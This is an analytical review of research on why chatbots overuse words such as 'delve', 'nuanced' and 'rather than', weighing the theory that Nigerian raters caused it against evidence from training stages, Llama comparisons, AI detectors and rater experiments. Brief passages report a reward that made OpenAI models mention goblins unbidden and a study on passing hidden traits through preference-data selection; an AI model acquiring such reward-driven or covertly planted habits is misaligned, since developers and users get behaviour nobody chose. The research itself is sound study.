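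The reported figures are enough to work out the right comparison. The standard error is 0.524 / 33.20, or about 0.016. The distance from an even split is 0.024, which gives

z = 0.024 / 0.016 ≈ 1.5

and a p-value of about 0.13, so the result is not significant by the usual standard. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55.5%.

The true uncertainty may be larger. Juzek and Ward report a variance between participants of 0.104. If this describes how much people's average preferences differed, the standard error for 213 participants is at least 0.022, and z falls to about 1. The data would then be compatible with either a slight preference for the words or no preference.

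In the pairs containing "nuanced", participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the rest. These pairs also had the largest differences in score, so participants seemed to dislike the word that tuning promoted most. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, as "delve" did earlier. That is plausible, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so excluding these pairs to get 54.5% means choosing the analysis after seeing the result.

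Even a real preference of 52.4% might not explain the overuse. "Nuanced" became over 80 times as common. By the formula for ideal tuning, a 52.4% preference would multiply the odds of a wording by about 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 120 at β = 0.02. The experiment had no comparison group outside the Global South, so it can't show whether the participants' region affected their choices. It also can't show whether raters like "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed the original focal words.

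### Demonstrations or comparisons

As with opinions, comparing a base model with its tuned version cannot show which stage caused a change. Llama 3.2's tuned version learned from demonstrations before DPO, and Meta also trained it for safety and for using software tools. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other steps is known to cause overuse of words, which leaves feedback as the most plausible cause. But demonstrations are an obvious alternative, because they teach vocabulary directly. To separate the effects of demonstrations and feedback, researchers need a copy of the model saved after the demonstrations and before DPO.

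Some overuse is present in base models, before any tuning, so raters can't have caused it there. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, including several base models, with human text on 24 features of style. Every model differed from human writers on at least 15 of them, and all 13 began sentences with "However" too often.

Recent studies have tracked particular word choices through the tuning of OLMo and Tülu, two families of open models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage.

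| Word choice | Base | After demonstrations | After comparisons (DPO) | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Serendipity" when asked to pick a word (OLMo 3.1, 32B) | 0% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| "Pesto" when asked to choose a sauce (OLMo 3, 7B) | 5% | 27% | 67% | not given |
| "Rather than" per 1,000 words, in papers written from 2019 abstracts (Tülu 3, 8B) | not tested | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
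| The same, from 2026 abstracts | not tested | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The first row comes from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which asked 105 models to pick any word. They chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In OLMo, the habit appeared with training on demonstrations, and later training weakened it. Parikh also gave the models 95 other prompts, such as "Name a tree", and measured how close each OLMo and Tülu copy came to the most common answers. Parikh followed three models through the training stages, two from OLMo and one from Tülu. In all three, training on demonstrations moved the model further towards those answers than any other stage did.

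Part of that step is learning to answer questions. To control for this, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model gave to a short list of popular answers. The base model of OLMo 3.1 already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories. Demonstrations did not raise that share, but they concentrated more probability on an answer that the base model already favoured.

OLMo could have come to overuse "serendipity" without anyone liking the word. It occurs in 395 of the model's 2.15 million demonstrations. In the examples that teach the model to use software tools, a simulated random-word generator returns it more often than any other word. Parikh cautions that this evidence shows only a correlation between the examples and the overuse.

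The sauce example comes from *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). In that example, the comparisons changed the model more than the demonstrations did, but this is weak evidence that raters like pesto, because DPO can evidently change a model's choices on a subject that the comparisons barely cover. DPO also shifted OLMo 3's choices of brands, yet the same study found almost no brand recommendations in the model's 260,000 comparisons.

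The raters in these projects were also often machines. A language model judged half of OLMo 3's comparisons, and GPT-4o judged Tülu 3's. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), OLMo 3's chat version learned from about 2.2 million demonstrations that draw on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. OLMo 3 could therefore have learned to favor certain words from OpenAI's models, regardless of who rated its own answers.

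### What happened to "rather than"

The last two rows of the table come from Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues' *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). They found that papers on language technology used "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019. They also had models write whole papers from real titles and abstracts. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, used the phrase about twice per 1,000 words in its first drafts, compared with 0.13 times for human authors in 2019. Three recent Claude models used it 0.7 to 1.2 times per 1,000 words.

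Their evidence on human raters is the most direct so far. They analyzed four public sets of comparisons to see whether answers containing "rather than" won more often, after controlling for length. In the two sets with human raters, answers with the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 58% and 55%. In the two sets judged by OpenAI's models, the figures were 0.99 and 1.09. These are correlations, and answers that use the phrase may be better in other ways.

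To isolate the effect of "rather than", the researchers scored 424 sentences from real papers with four open reward models. All four gave a lower reward when the researchers deleted the "rather than" clause. Most of the drop came from the shorter length, since replacing the clause with one of the same length but no contrast recovered most of the reward. But the original sentences still scored higher on average than these replacements with every reward model.

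Yet Tülu 3 did not use "rather than" more after feedback training, even though GPT-4o had slightly favoured answers that contained it. The test could have missed a modest change, because each saved copy of the model used the phrase only 21 to 26 times across about 100 papers. But it shows that a slight preference in the comparisons need not lead to noticeable overuse. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect the cause lies in the preference data and objectives of commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect.

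A Mandarin construction gives a different result for the same model. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which five commercial models used at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate of human writers. In all five families of open models they tested, the construction became more common after training on demonstrations. It became more common again after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with a saved copy from that stage. In both families' comparisons, the preferred answers were more likely to contain it than the rejected ones, by 15% for Tülu 3 and 27% for OLMo 2.

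But ten of the 12 open models still used the construction at most about half as often as people do, so these increases did not amount to overuse. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and propose retraining a model on the same comparisons with only the construction edited out, to test whether the comparisons cause the increase.

The studies that separate the training stages show that both demonstrations and comparisons can make a word more common, and that how much each contributes varies by word and by model. None of them traced "delve" or "nuanced" through the stages, so the origin of the best-known focal words is still unknown.

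### Goblins

Only the developer can inspect every stage of a commercial model's training. OpenAI has published one such investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which reports that the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

The increase was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, for which OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made the mentions roughly 80 times as frequent per response as elsewhere.

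OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was not.

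OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which engineers reuse some of a model's outputs as demonstrations for later training, so later models can learn a rewarded habit by imitation. When OpenAI searched the demonstrations for GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and unusually many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. An outsider who could examine only GPT-5.5 might trace the habit to its demonstrations and miss the reward that started it in an earlier model.

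This is good evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit that nobody wanted. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but has not reported the effect of each change separately. It also has not said whether human judgments shaped the reward, so the case does not show that raters preferred responses mentioning goblins.

### After "delve"

Overused words change from one model to the next. When Juzek and Ward repeated their 2024 test with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" had become much less common and "underscore" much more common.

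| Uses per million words | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | PubMed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183 | 23 | 0.3 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| emphasizing | 138 | 368 | 9.9 |
| underscores | 60 | 1,049 | 4.9 |
| underscore | 18 | 1,365 | 7.9 |

Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, or that raters may have started to mark down words they recognized as typical of chatbots. They say the test itself could also have contributed, because GPT-4o-mini worked from summaries written by ChatGPT-3.5 and was instructed to act as a world-leading scientist.

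Published writing has changed in a similar way. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* reports that "underscores" appeared in 0.8% of MDPI articles in 2021 and in 22.8% in 2025. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that words typical of chatbots were about twice as common in engineering abstracts in 2025 as expected from earlier trends. Use of these words fell in the second half of that year, while use of emphatic words kept rising.

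The best words for detecting AI writing have changed too. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) looked for the common words that best distinguish recent abstracts from those of 2022. For 2024, the words were "enhance", "employ", "address", "impact", "utilize" and "within". For 2025, they were "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight". The method counts single words, so its lists can't include constructions such as "rather than".

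If raters' dialect or taste led ChatGPT-3.5 to overuse "delve", the same explanation has to account for the word's decline in GPT-4o-mini and the rise of "underscore". OpenAI might have hired different raters, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

Word counts from journals are a poor guide to what models do, because authors edit the text. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* cites work by Geng and Trotta, who found that words such as "delve" declined in arXiv abstracts soon after people publicized them as signs of AI. Geng and Trotta attribute the decline to authors changing how they use the tools. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted their own paper partly with Claude and deleted ten uses of "rather than" by hand. To find out whether a model still overuses a word, a researcher has to count it in the model's own output.

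## Testing the claim that overused words come from raters' dialects

Word counts can show that a model overuses "delve", but not the cause. The best-known explanation is that African raters, particularly Nigerians, led ChatGPT to overuse the word because it is common in their English. This claim spread before anyone had tested it, and researchers have since tested parts of it, mostly with small samples.

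### How the explanation spread

In April 2024 the investor and essayist Paul Graham posted on X about a cold email that contained the word "delve". Graham disliked the word, but his point was that it is "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". The post drew over 17 million views, according to *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026). The Nigerian news site TheCable (2024) reported that Graham also argued that people use certain words only in writing, when they want to sound clever.

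Many Nigerians objected, some replying that their schools had taught them such words and that Nigerians used them in formal writing long before chatbots. Elnathan John, a Nigerian writer, recalled that teachers flogged pupils for speaking their own languages, and said that people in the West still doubted Africans' knowledge. Another user called "delve" normal in "Nigeria and many places". These replies are good evidence that Nigerians use "delve", but they don't show whether Nigerians use it more than Indians or Americans do.

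About a week later, the Guardian's technology newsletter offered an explanation based on training. In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Hern (2024) wrote that AI companies send feedback work to poorer countries where English speakers cost less to hire. The newsletter added that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. According to the newsletter, the workers wrote examples in their own English, which produced a system that "writes slightly like an African".

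Hern gave good evidence that "delve" was overused but little evidence for the rest of the claim. Half a percent of articles on PubMed contained the word, 10 to 100 times more than a few years earlier. Hern gave no figure or source for how often people use it in Nigeria. As evidence about the workers, Hern quoted an earlier report about Mophat Okinyi, who had moderated content for ChatGPT in Nairobi. But Okinyi worked in Kenya, not Nigeria, and content moderators do not write or compare a chatbot's answers.

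The theory caught on anyway. The programmer Simon Willison shared the newsletter and called its explanation "a pretty solid theory". Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, told readers on LinkedIn that they now knew where "delve" came from, and wondered whether Nigerian raters were also the reason ChatGPT's emails were so polite.

Ugwuanyi, a linguist at the University of Nigeria, objects to both the theory and its tone. Hern called it "the final indignity" that African English would now sound like AI, and Ugwuanyi reads this as treating African English as legitimate only if it doesn't resemble a machine. Ugwuanyi also points out that ChatGPT used other words more than "delve", which came ninth in one list drawn from 50,000 ChatGPT responses, behind "explore", "captivate" and "tapestry", and 36th in another. Hern's newsletter also mentions "explore" and "tapestry" but offers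 no evidence that they are especially Nigerian, and an explanation based on dialect ought to cover more than one word on the list.

For Hern's theory to hold, Nigerians must use "delve" more than other people do, Nigerian raters must have worked on the model, and tuning must have moved the model's English towards theirs.

### How common "delve" is in Nigerian English

Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, a set of matched collections of speech and writing from different countries, and found no regional variety that favours their 21 focal words. But most of the national collections have only about a million words. A word that occurs twice per million words in one country and four times in another would appear about two and four times in these collections, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

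Ugwuanyi searched a much larger source, the NOW corpus of online news, for "delve into". The phrase appeared 1.47 to 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024. It was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigerian and Ghanaian English were not near the top.

This ranking is the best evidence against a specifically Nigerian "delve", but it doesn't quite contradict Hern, who compared Nigeria only with England and the United States. Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be well above both. Ugwuanyi doesn't give each country's rate, so the ranking doesn't settle Hern's comparison. The corpus also consists of news rather than business English, and it runs from 2010 to the present. If the ranking covers all those years, it includes some in which journalists may have been using ChatGPT,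 so a country could rank high because its newsrooms adopted the tool early.

The only published figures comparing Nigerian and American usage come from Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*. Chooi found "delve" 12 times per million in Nigerian writing and 3 times per million in American writing, based on five and 22 occurrences respectively.

Even those small counts are probably too high. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words that contain "delve" (including "delves" and "delved"), and a word in the middle of a sentence forms a pair with both the word before it and the word after it. So five pairs may come from only three uses. If Nigerians wrote the word at the American rate, a sample of this size would contain three or more uses about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if the uses were independent, but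 one writer who liked the word could have supplied all three.

Chooi's Nigerian text comes from the written part of the International Corpus of English, the collection that Juzek and Ward searched, while the American text comes from a different corpus with a different mix of genres. Some of the fourfold gap could therefore be due to differences in genre. On this evidence, "delve" may well be more common in Nigerian than in American English, but it doesn't seem to be distinctively Nigerian, and raters from India or Malaysia would explain its overuse at least as well.

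### Whether Nigerian raters trained the models

Public records connect African workers to the data company Scale AI, and Scale AI to the developers. The Washington Post (2023) reported that Scale did work for Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Scale ran Remotasks, a platform on which people around the world did small online jobs. Scale AI confirmed in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) that its contractors worldwide supported RLHF and model training. Musau (2024) reported in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* that the jobs included copywriting and AI model training.

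The records do not connect particular workers to particular models. Remotasks also offered work such as labelling images, so a Nigerian worker on the platform may never have seen a chatbot's answer. OpenAI and Meta have not said who rated answers for ChatGPT or Llama 2. The only African in OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's raters was Zimbabwean.

In March 2024, Scale closed Remotasks to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Many found out when they tried to log in and saw a message saying the company could not provide service in their location. Jon Gold, summarizing an investigation by the news site Rest of World, writes that a Scale spokesperson attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols".

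Okinyi, the moderator in Hern's newsletter, had also worked on Remotasks. In Okinyi (2024), *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers*, former workers describe frozen payments from December 2023, closed accounts in March, and automated systems that judged the quality of their work.

The closure gave Chooi a natural experiment, because Meta released Llama 2 before it, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 about four months after it, in July 2024. If Nigerian raters helped tune Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, Llama 2 should show more influence from their English.

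Both parts of that condition are guesses. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale, and cites Meta's purchase of 49% of the company in 2025. That is weak evidence about who rated answers in 2023, and the Post's list of clients is better. Llama 3.1 may still have been trained on Nigerians' judgments, since Meta could have reused ones made before March 2024 or hired Nigerian raters through another company. Chooi skipped Llama 3 because Meta released it only six weeks after the closure and could have reused earlier judgments, but the same is true of Llama 3.1, released three months later.

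### Llama before and after the closure

Chooi used base and tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The four models answered the prompts in two standard test sets, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and each model's answers contained between 224,000 and 257,000 word pairs. Chooi then calculated what share of each model's pairs was "it is", what share was "of the", and so on, and did the same for the Nigerian and American texts.

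To compare two such lists of shares, P and Q, Chooi used the Jensen-Shannon distance. It measures how far each list is from their average, M:

M = (P + Q) / 2

distance = √( ½ KL(P from M) + ½ KL(Q from M) )

Developers also use KL divergence to penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no pair in common. The table's last column shows how much closer a model is to the Nigerian text than to the American text.

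| Model | Distance from Nigerian text | Distance from American text | American minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Both base models have the same difference, 0.0149. Tuning raised it by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. Chooi concludes that Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moved away from it, as the theory predicts.

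The first two columns show that neither model moved closer to Nigerian English. Llama 2 chat is further than its base model from both the Nigerian text, by 0.0033, and the American text, by 0.0066. Llama 3.1 moved much further from both, by 0.0176 from the Nigerian text and 0.0160 from the American. The result that supports the theory is the small difference between Llama 2 chat's two movements, both of which were in the wrong direction.

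Both base models are also closer to the Nigerian text than to the American text, and this gap is more than four times as large as the change that tuning made to it in Llama 2. These models had not been trained on raters' feedback, and their training text probably contained far more American than Nigerian English. The corpora must therefore differ in something besides nationality. The small size of the Nigerian sample is probably not the reason, because a small sample misses more word pairs by chance, which tends to make it look further from the models. Genre is more plausible, and Chooi names it as a key limitation. The pairs that marked the American text included "i was", "and then" and "do you", which suggest stories and conversation. If the Nigerian text contains more essays and reports, a model that starts to write more formally will appear to move towards Nigerian English.

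Chooi reports no margin of error for the distances, and a shift of 0.003 on a distance of 0.7 is small enough to need one. Generating the answers again with a different random seed would show how much the last column varies by chance.

Comparing tuned models with base models is also difficult because base models often fail to answer. When Chooi asked for actors who had started on Broadway, the base version of Llama 3.1 responded with a different question and then printed the same paragraph about Broadway twice. The tuned version produced a numbered list of actors. Some of the difference in word pairs between the two therefore comes from the tuned version answering instead of rambling. The two tuned models are closer to each other (0.6011) than either is to its own base model (0.6486 and 0.6691), so most of the changes that tuning made to Llama's wording were common to both releases, regardless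 of who the raters were.

The two releases also differ in model size, and Chooi acknowledges that Meta may have used different demonstrations, which could change a model's style as much as new raters would. Chooi suggests a better test using the same closure. It affected Kenyan workers but not Filipino ones, so tuned models released afterward should have lost some resemblance to Kenyan English and kept their resemblance to Philippine English. New Zealand English could serve as a control, since few raters are likely to come from there. Finding the predicted order across four or five varieties would be much stronger evidence than one contrast between two mismatched corpora.

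### "Delve" in the two Llamas

The natural experiment can also test the claim about "delve", the word that started the argument. If Nigerian raters caused its overuse, Llama 2 chat should use it more than Llama 3.1 instruct does.

| Text | Word pairs with "delve" | All word pairs | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3 |
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12 |
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 256,597 | 4 |
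| Llama 2 chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 243,634 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 instruct | 12 | 243,718 | 49 |

The model that supposedly had no Nigerian raters uses "delve" most. Chooi notes instead that tuning increased the word about eightfold in Llama 2 and sixfold in Llama 3.1, but rightly declines to draw a conclusion from such rare events. If the base version of Llama 2 had produced two pairs with "delve" instead of one, its increase would have been fourfold, smaller than Llama 3.1's. The difference between 7 and 12 pairs could easily be chance as well. The counts do suggest that tuning made "delve" considerably more common in both models, so something other than the Remotasks workers in Nigeria was probably enough to cause the increase.

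The tuned Llama 2 also uses the word about 2.5 times as often as the Nigerian writers do, and the tuned Llama 3.1 about 4 times as often. This fits poorly with Hern's version of the theory, in which workers wrote examples and the model copied their English. Copying should bring a model close to the raters' own rate, not far beyond it. Feedback on pairs of answers could push the rate higher, since strong tuning can turn a slight preference into a large one. But then what raters like to read matters more than how they write, and people may reward words that they seldom write.

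Juzek and Ward suggest another way raters could cause the overuse of certain words. Raters are often underpaid and short of time, and a hurried rater, whatever their dialect, may treat certain words as a sign of quality instead of judging the content. Nobody has tested this either, and Juzek and Ward point out that recreating such working conditions ethically in a study would be hard.

GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 after the Remotasks closure, used "delves" far less than ChatGPT-3.5 did. A defender of the theory might cite this drop as evidence, but the plain form "delve" hardly changed in Juzek and Ward's test, at 19 uses per million words in the older model and 18 in the newer one. If "delves" had declined because the raters who spoke the dialect left, "delve" should have declined too.

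### Contractions

Chooi also looked for the word pairs that best fit the theory, scoring each pair by multiplying how much more common it is in Nigerian than in American text by how much more its frequency rose with tuning in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. "It is" and "is not" ranked near the top on the Nigerian side, and "it's a" and "it's not" on the American side.

Chooi connects this to research on formality in Nigeria. Most Nigerians learn English at school rather than at home, formal English there is a mark of education, and "colloquial English" can mean bad English. Raters with that background might well prefer "it is" to "it's". Chooi also cites a survey in which 87% of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing, which weakens the argument if most raters were young.

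One objection is that tuning makes every model more formal. Chooi answers that Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions, so formality can't be a general effect of tuning. The ranked lists alone can't establish this. The score depends on the difference between the two models, so "it is" would also score highly if only Llama 3.1 had changed.

Even if Chooi is right about both shifts, Meta could have caused them by asking for a more conversational style in the newer model. Style guides often cover contractions. Careful writers everywhere also avoid them, so avoiding them doesn't distinguish Nigerian raters from Indian ones, or from Americans who think a helpful assistant should sound professional. The other pairs on the Nigerian side, including "of the", "such as" and "can be", are common in formal prose in any country.

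The contractions are the most interesting part of Chooi's results because they are frequent enough to measure properly. It would take little work to count them in each model's output and compare the counts with those in Nigerian and American texts of the same genre.

### Em dashes and dialect grammar

Once people had accepted the theory for "delve", some applied it to other habits. An article on McGill University's website cites Hern in a discussion of why chatbots use so many em dashes. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, found that em dashes made up 0.022% of the words in a dataset of Nigerian English. An academic study that Goedecke cites puts the rate in English generally between 0.25% and 0.275%. If raters used em dashes less than a tenth as often as other writers, they probably weren't the source of the habit.

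The comparison is rough because it sets one dataset against another study's estimate, and the two may count dashes differently, for example if Nigerian writers type hyphens instead. But the gap is large and in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Goedecke still accepts the dialect explanation for "delve" and concludes only that the overuse of "delve" and the overuse of dashes have different causes.

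Goedecke's own explanation is that developers began to train on scanned print books, many of them old, and that English writers used dashes most around 1860. But Goedecke estimates that the old books contain only about 30% more em dashes than modern prose, which is far less than the roughly tenfold increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company added more em dashes because users liked them. If so, the habit came from the company's decision to follow its customers' preferences.

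Grammar gives another test, because it marks a dialect more clearly than word frequency does. "Delve", for example, is standard English everywhere. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists features that linguists have documented in Nigerian English, such as "I am smelling something burning", "furnitures", and "isn't it" at the end of any statement. Chatbots don't normally write like this. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as understanding many kinds of English but answering in a standard, US-leaning one.

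This is weak evidence against raters' influence, since raters have good reasons to keep their dialect out of their work. Ugwuanyi argues that companies instruct them to reward correctness, and that they come to apply standard norms even when these conflict with their own English. So the theory can only apply to formal vocabulary, where a rater's habits don't look like mistakes.

Painter and colleagues also deliberately trained models to write in dialect. They first trained three open models further on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English. They then built roughly 12,000 to 18,000 preference pairs each for Australian, Indian and Northern British English. In every pair, the preferred answer was a dialect rewrite of the rejected standard one. Judges reliably recognized the tuned models' text as dialect. Ordinary raters almost never choose between dialect and standard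 versions of the same answer, which may be why their grammar doesn't show up in models' writing.

### Writers mistaken for chatbots

Hern also predicted in the newsletter that if AI English sounds African, readers will take Africans for machines. This has happened to individual writers, including Olang, a Kenyan who spent days on a proposal and was then asked to rewrite it "with a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT.

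Olang agrees that the styles are similar but gives a different reason. Kenyan pupils prepared for a 40-minute composition paper that could decide which secondary school they entered. Teachers drilled them in lists of impressive words, linking phrases, balanced sentences and a conclusion that returned to the opening proverb. Olang traces this style to the formal English of the British Empire, and thinks language models learned something similar from two centuries of books, academic papers and legal documents. On this account, Kenyan writing and ChatGPT's have a common source, so they would be similar even if no Kenyan had ever rated an answer.

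This explanation fits the overuse of "However" better than the overuse of "delve". Base models already begin too many sentences with "However", the kind of linking word that Olang's teachers wanted. But "delve" is rare in most of the formal text that researchers have counted, and the base versions of Llama used it at close to human rates.

AI detectors can lead to the same accusation that Olang's client made. The best-known evidence that they are unfair to some writers comes from a 2023 study, which *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarizes. The study tested seven detectors on English essays that Chinese students had written for a language exam, and one detector flagged nearly 98% of them as AI-written. People often cite this result on behalf of African writers, but it has a different cause from the "delve" problem. The detectors flagged the students' essays because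 the vocabulary was simple and predictable, whereas Graham distrusted the email because of a word he thought too fancy.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. One detector correctly flagged none of the manuscripts written before ChatGPT as AI-written, while another flagged all of them.

Park and colleagues then ran the detectors on the same manuscripts after native speakers had edited them. One detector's false-alarm rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. If AI English mostly resembled non-native English, editing by native speakers should have made the texts look more human to all the detectors. The manuscripts did not come specifically from African writers, so the results can't show whether Nigerian English is especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

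Pangram, the detector that matters most in recent disputes, was not among the 13. In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, and days later The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost the whole story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the technology is biased against African writers (Mutsaka 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize Winner Rejects Claim He Used AI*). NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the prize's organizers examined drafts and file timestamps, established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand. According to Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation*, they cleared him on 12 November without relying on any detector.

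NPR notes that the authors in this year's other prize disputes were also not white. That pattern could come from biased software or from people choosing which writers to check.

The Atlantic told NPR that the AI detector Pangram had classed the stories of all 25 previous Caine Prize winners as fully human. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a detector that wrongly flagged 11% of such stories would still classify all 25 correctly about one time in 20. In *Does African Writing Sound Like AI?*, the blogger Cremieux ran Pangram on archived articles from the Pan African Review. It flagged none from before language models became available and a growing share afterwards. Cremieux openly admires Pangram and could use only articles saved by the Internet Archive, but anyone can repeat the test. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false alarms on non-native writing.

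If tuning had given chatbots a broadly African style, a chatbot detector should often flag African writing from before chatbots existed, and Pangram apparently does not. This evidence concerns the style of whole texts, so chatbots may still have picked up a few words from African raters. It also doesn't help an applicant whose reader, like Graham, judges by a single word.

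## Training the same model on feedback from different raters

Chooi compared Llama models from before and after Scale AI shut out its Nigerian workers, but Meta had changed more than the raters between the two releases. Researchers can avoid this problem with a controlled experiment, in which they collect ratings of the same answers from two groups of people, train one copy of a model on each group's ratings, and compare the copies. Both copies start with the same pretraining text, demonstrations and assistant character, so if they differ by more than chance, the raters caused the difference.

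### What has to stay the same

Both groups should judge the same answers to the same prompts. Otherwise, if Chileans mostly asked about football and Britons about gardening, models trained on their ratings could differ because of the topics. PRISM's raters did not judge the same answers, because each person rated answers in their own conversations. The version of PRISM used in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), by Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, has about 8,000 ratings of about 8,000 different items, so hardly any item has two raters.

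Each group of raters should also supply the same amount of data. Training on more comparisons usually changes a model more, so a group that supplied twice as many could seem to have stronger views than it does.

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so researchers should train each copy several times with different random seeds. Changing the seed doesn't show how much the results depend on which people happened to sign up as raters, however. To measure that, researchers can split all the raters into two groups at random and train a copy on each group's feedback. If the models trained on women's and men's feedback differ no more than these two do, the comparison gives no evidence that the raters' gender affected the models.

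Researchers should test the copies on what the raters judged, to see whether the training worked, and on what they did not judge, to see whether its effect spreads. The way preference data is selected can pass on traits that nobody would find by reading the data. For example, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes using a model instructed to respond in Spanish to select comparisons from a dataset that contains no Spanish. Human raters do not select data so systematically, so the paper is a reason to look for hidden effects but not evidence that raters cause them.

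Changing who writes the training text is a different experiment from changing who rates the answers. Williams and colleagues tested models trained on Reddit text, which show how a group's own words affect a model, as demonstrations would, but not how the group's choices between answers affect it.

### Women and men, liberals and conservatives

Ali and colleagues came close to this design. They took prompts about gender from existing safety tests and had an open model, Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, answer them. To vary the answers, they sometimes told it to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a promoter of equality. They kept 1,761 answers and translated them for the German participants. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five randomly chosen answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375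 ratings.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so if 50% of women's ratings were above some cutoff, about 45% of men's would be. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

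The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and from men, from liberals and from conservatives, and from White and from Black participants, using the same number of ratings for both groups in each pair. They started with seven "uncensored" models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent. The table shows the differences, averaged over the seven models.

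| Groups compared | Scale | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

About five more answers in a hundred therefore counted as emotionally aware when the model was trained on liberals' feedback than when it was trained on conservatives' feedback. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by 0.083 over the untuned models, and training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242. The political gap is more than half the size of the training effect on emotional awareness, and the gender gap is about a seventh of the effect on toxicity.

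These are probably among the largest gaps in the data, because Ali and colleagues chose the main scale for each pair of groups according to where the groups' ratings had already differed. The p-values also treat the seven starting models as independent repeats, although two are Wizard-Vicunas and three are Llama 3 models. All seven models trained on Black raters' feedback learned from the same people. The study had 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings per scale, so an odd habit among a few of them could show up in all seven models.

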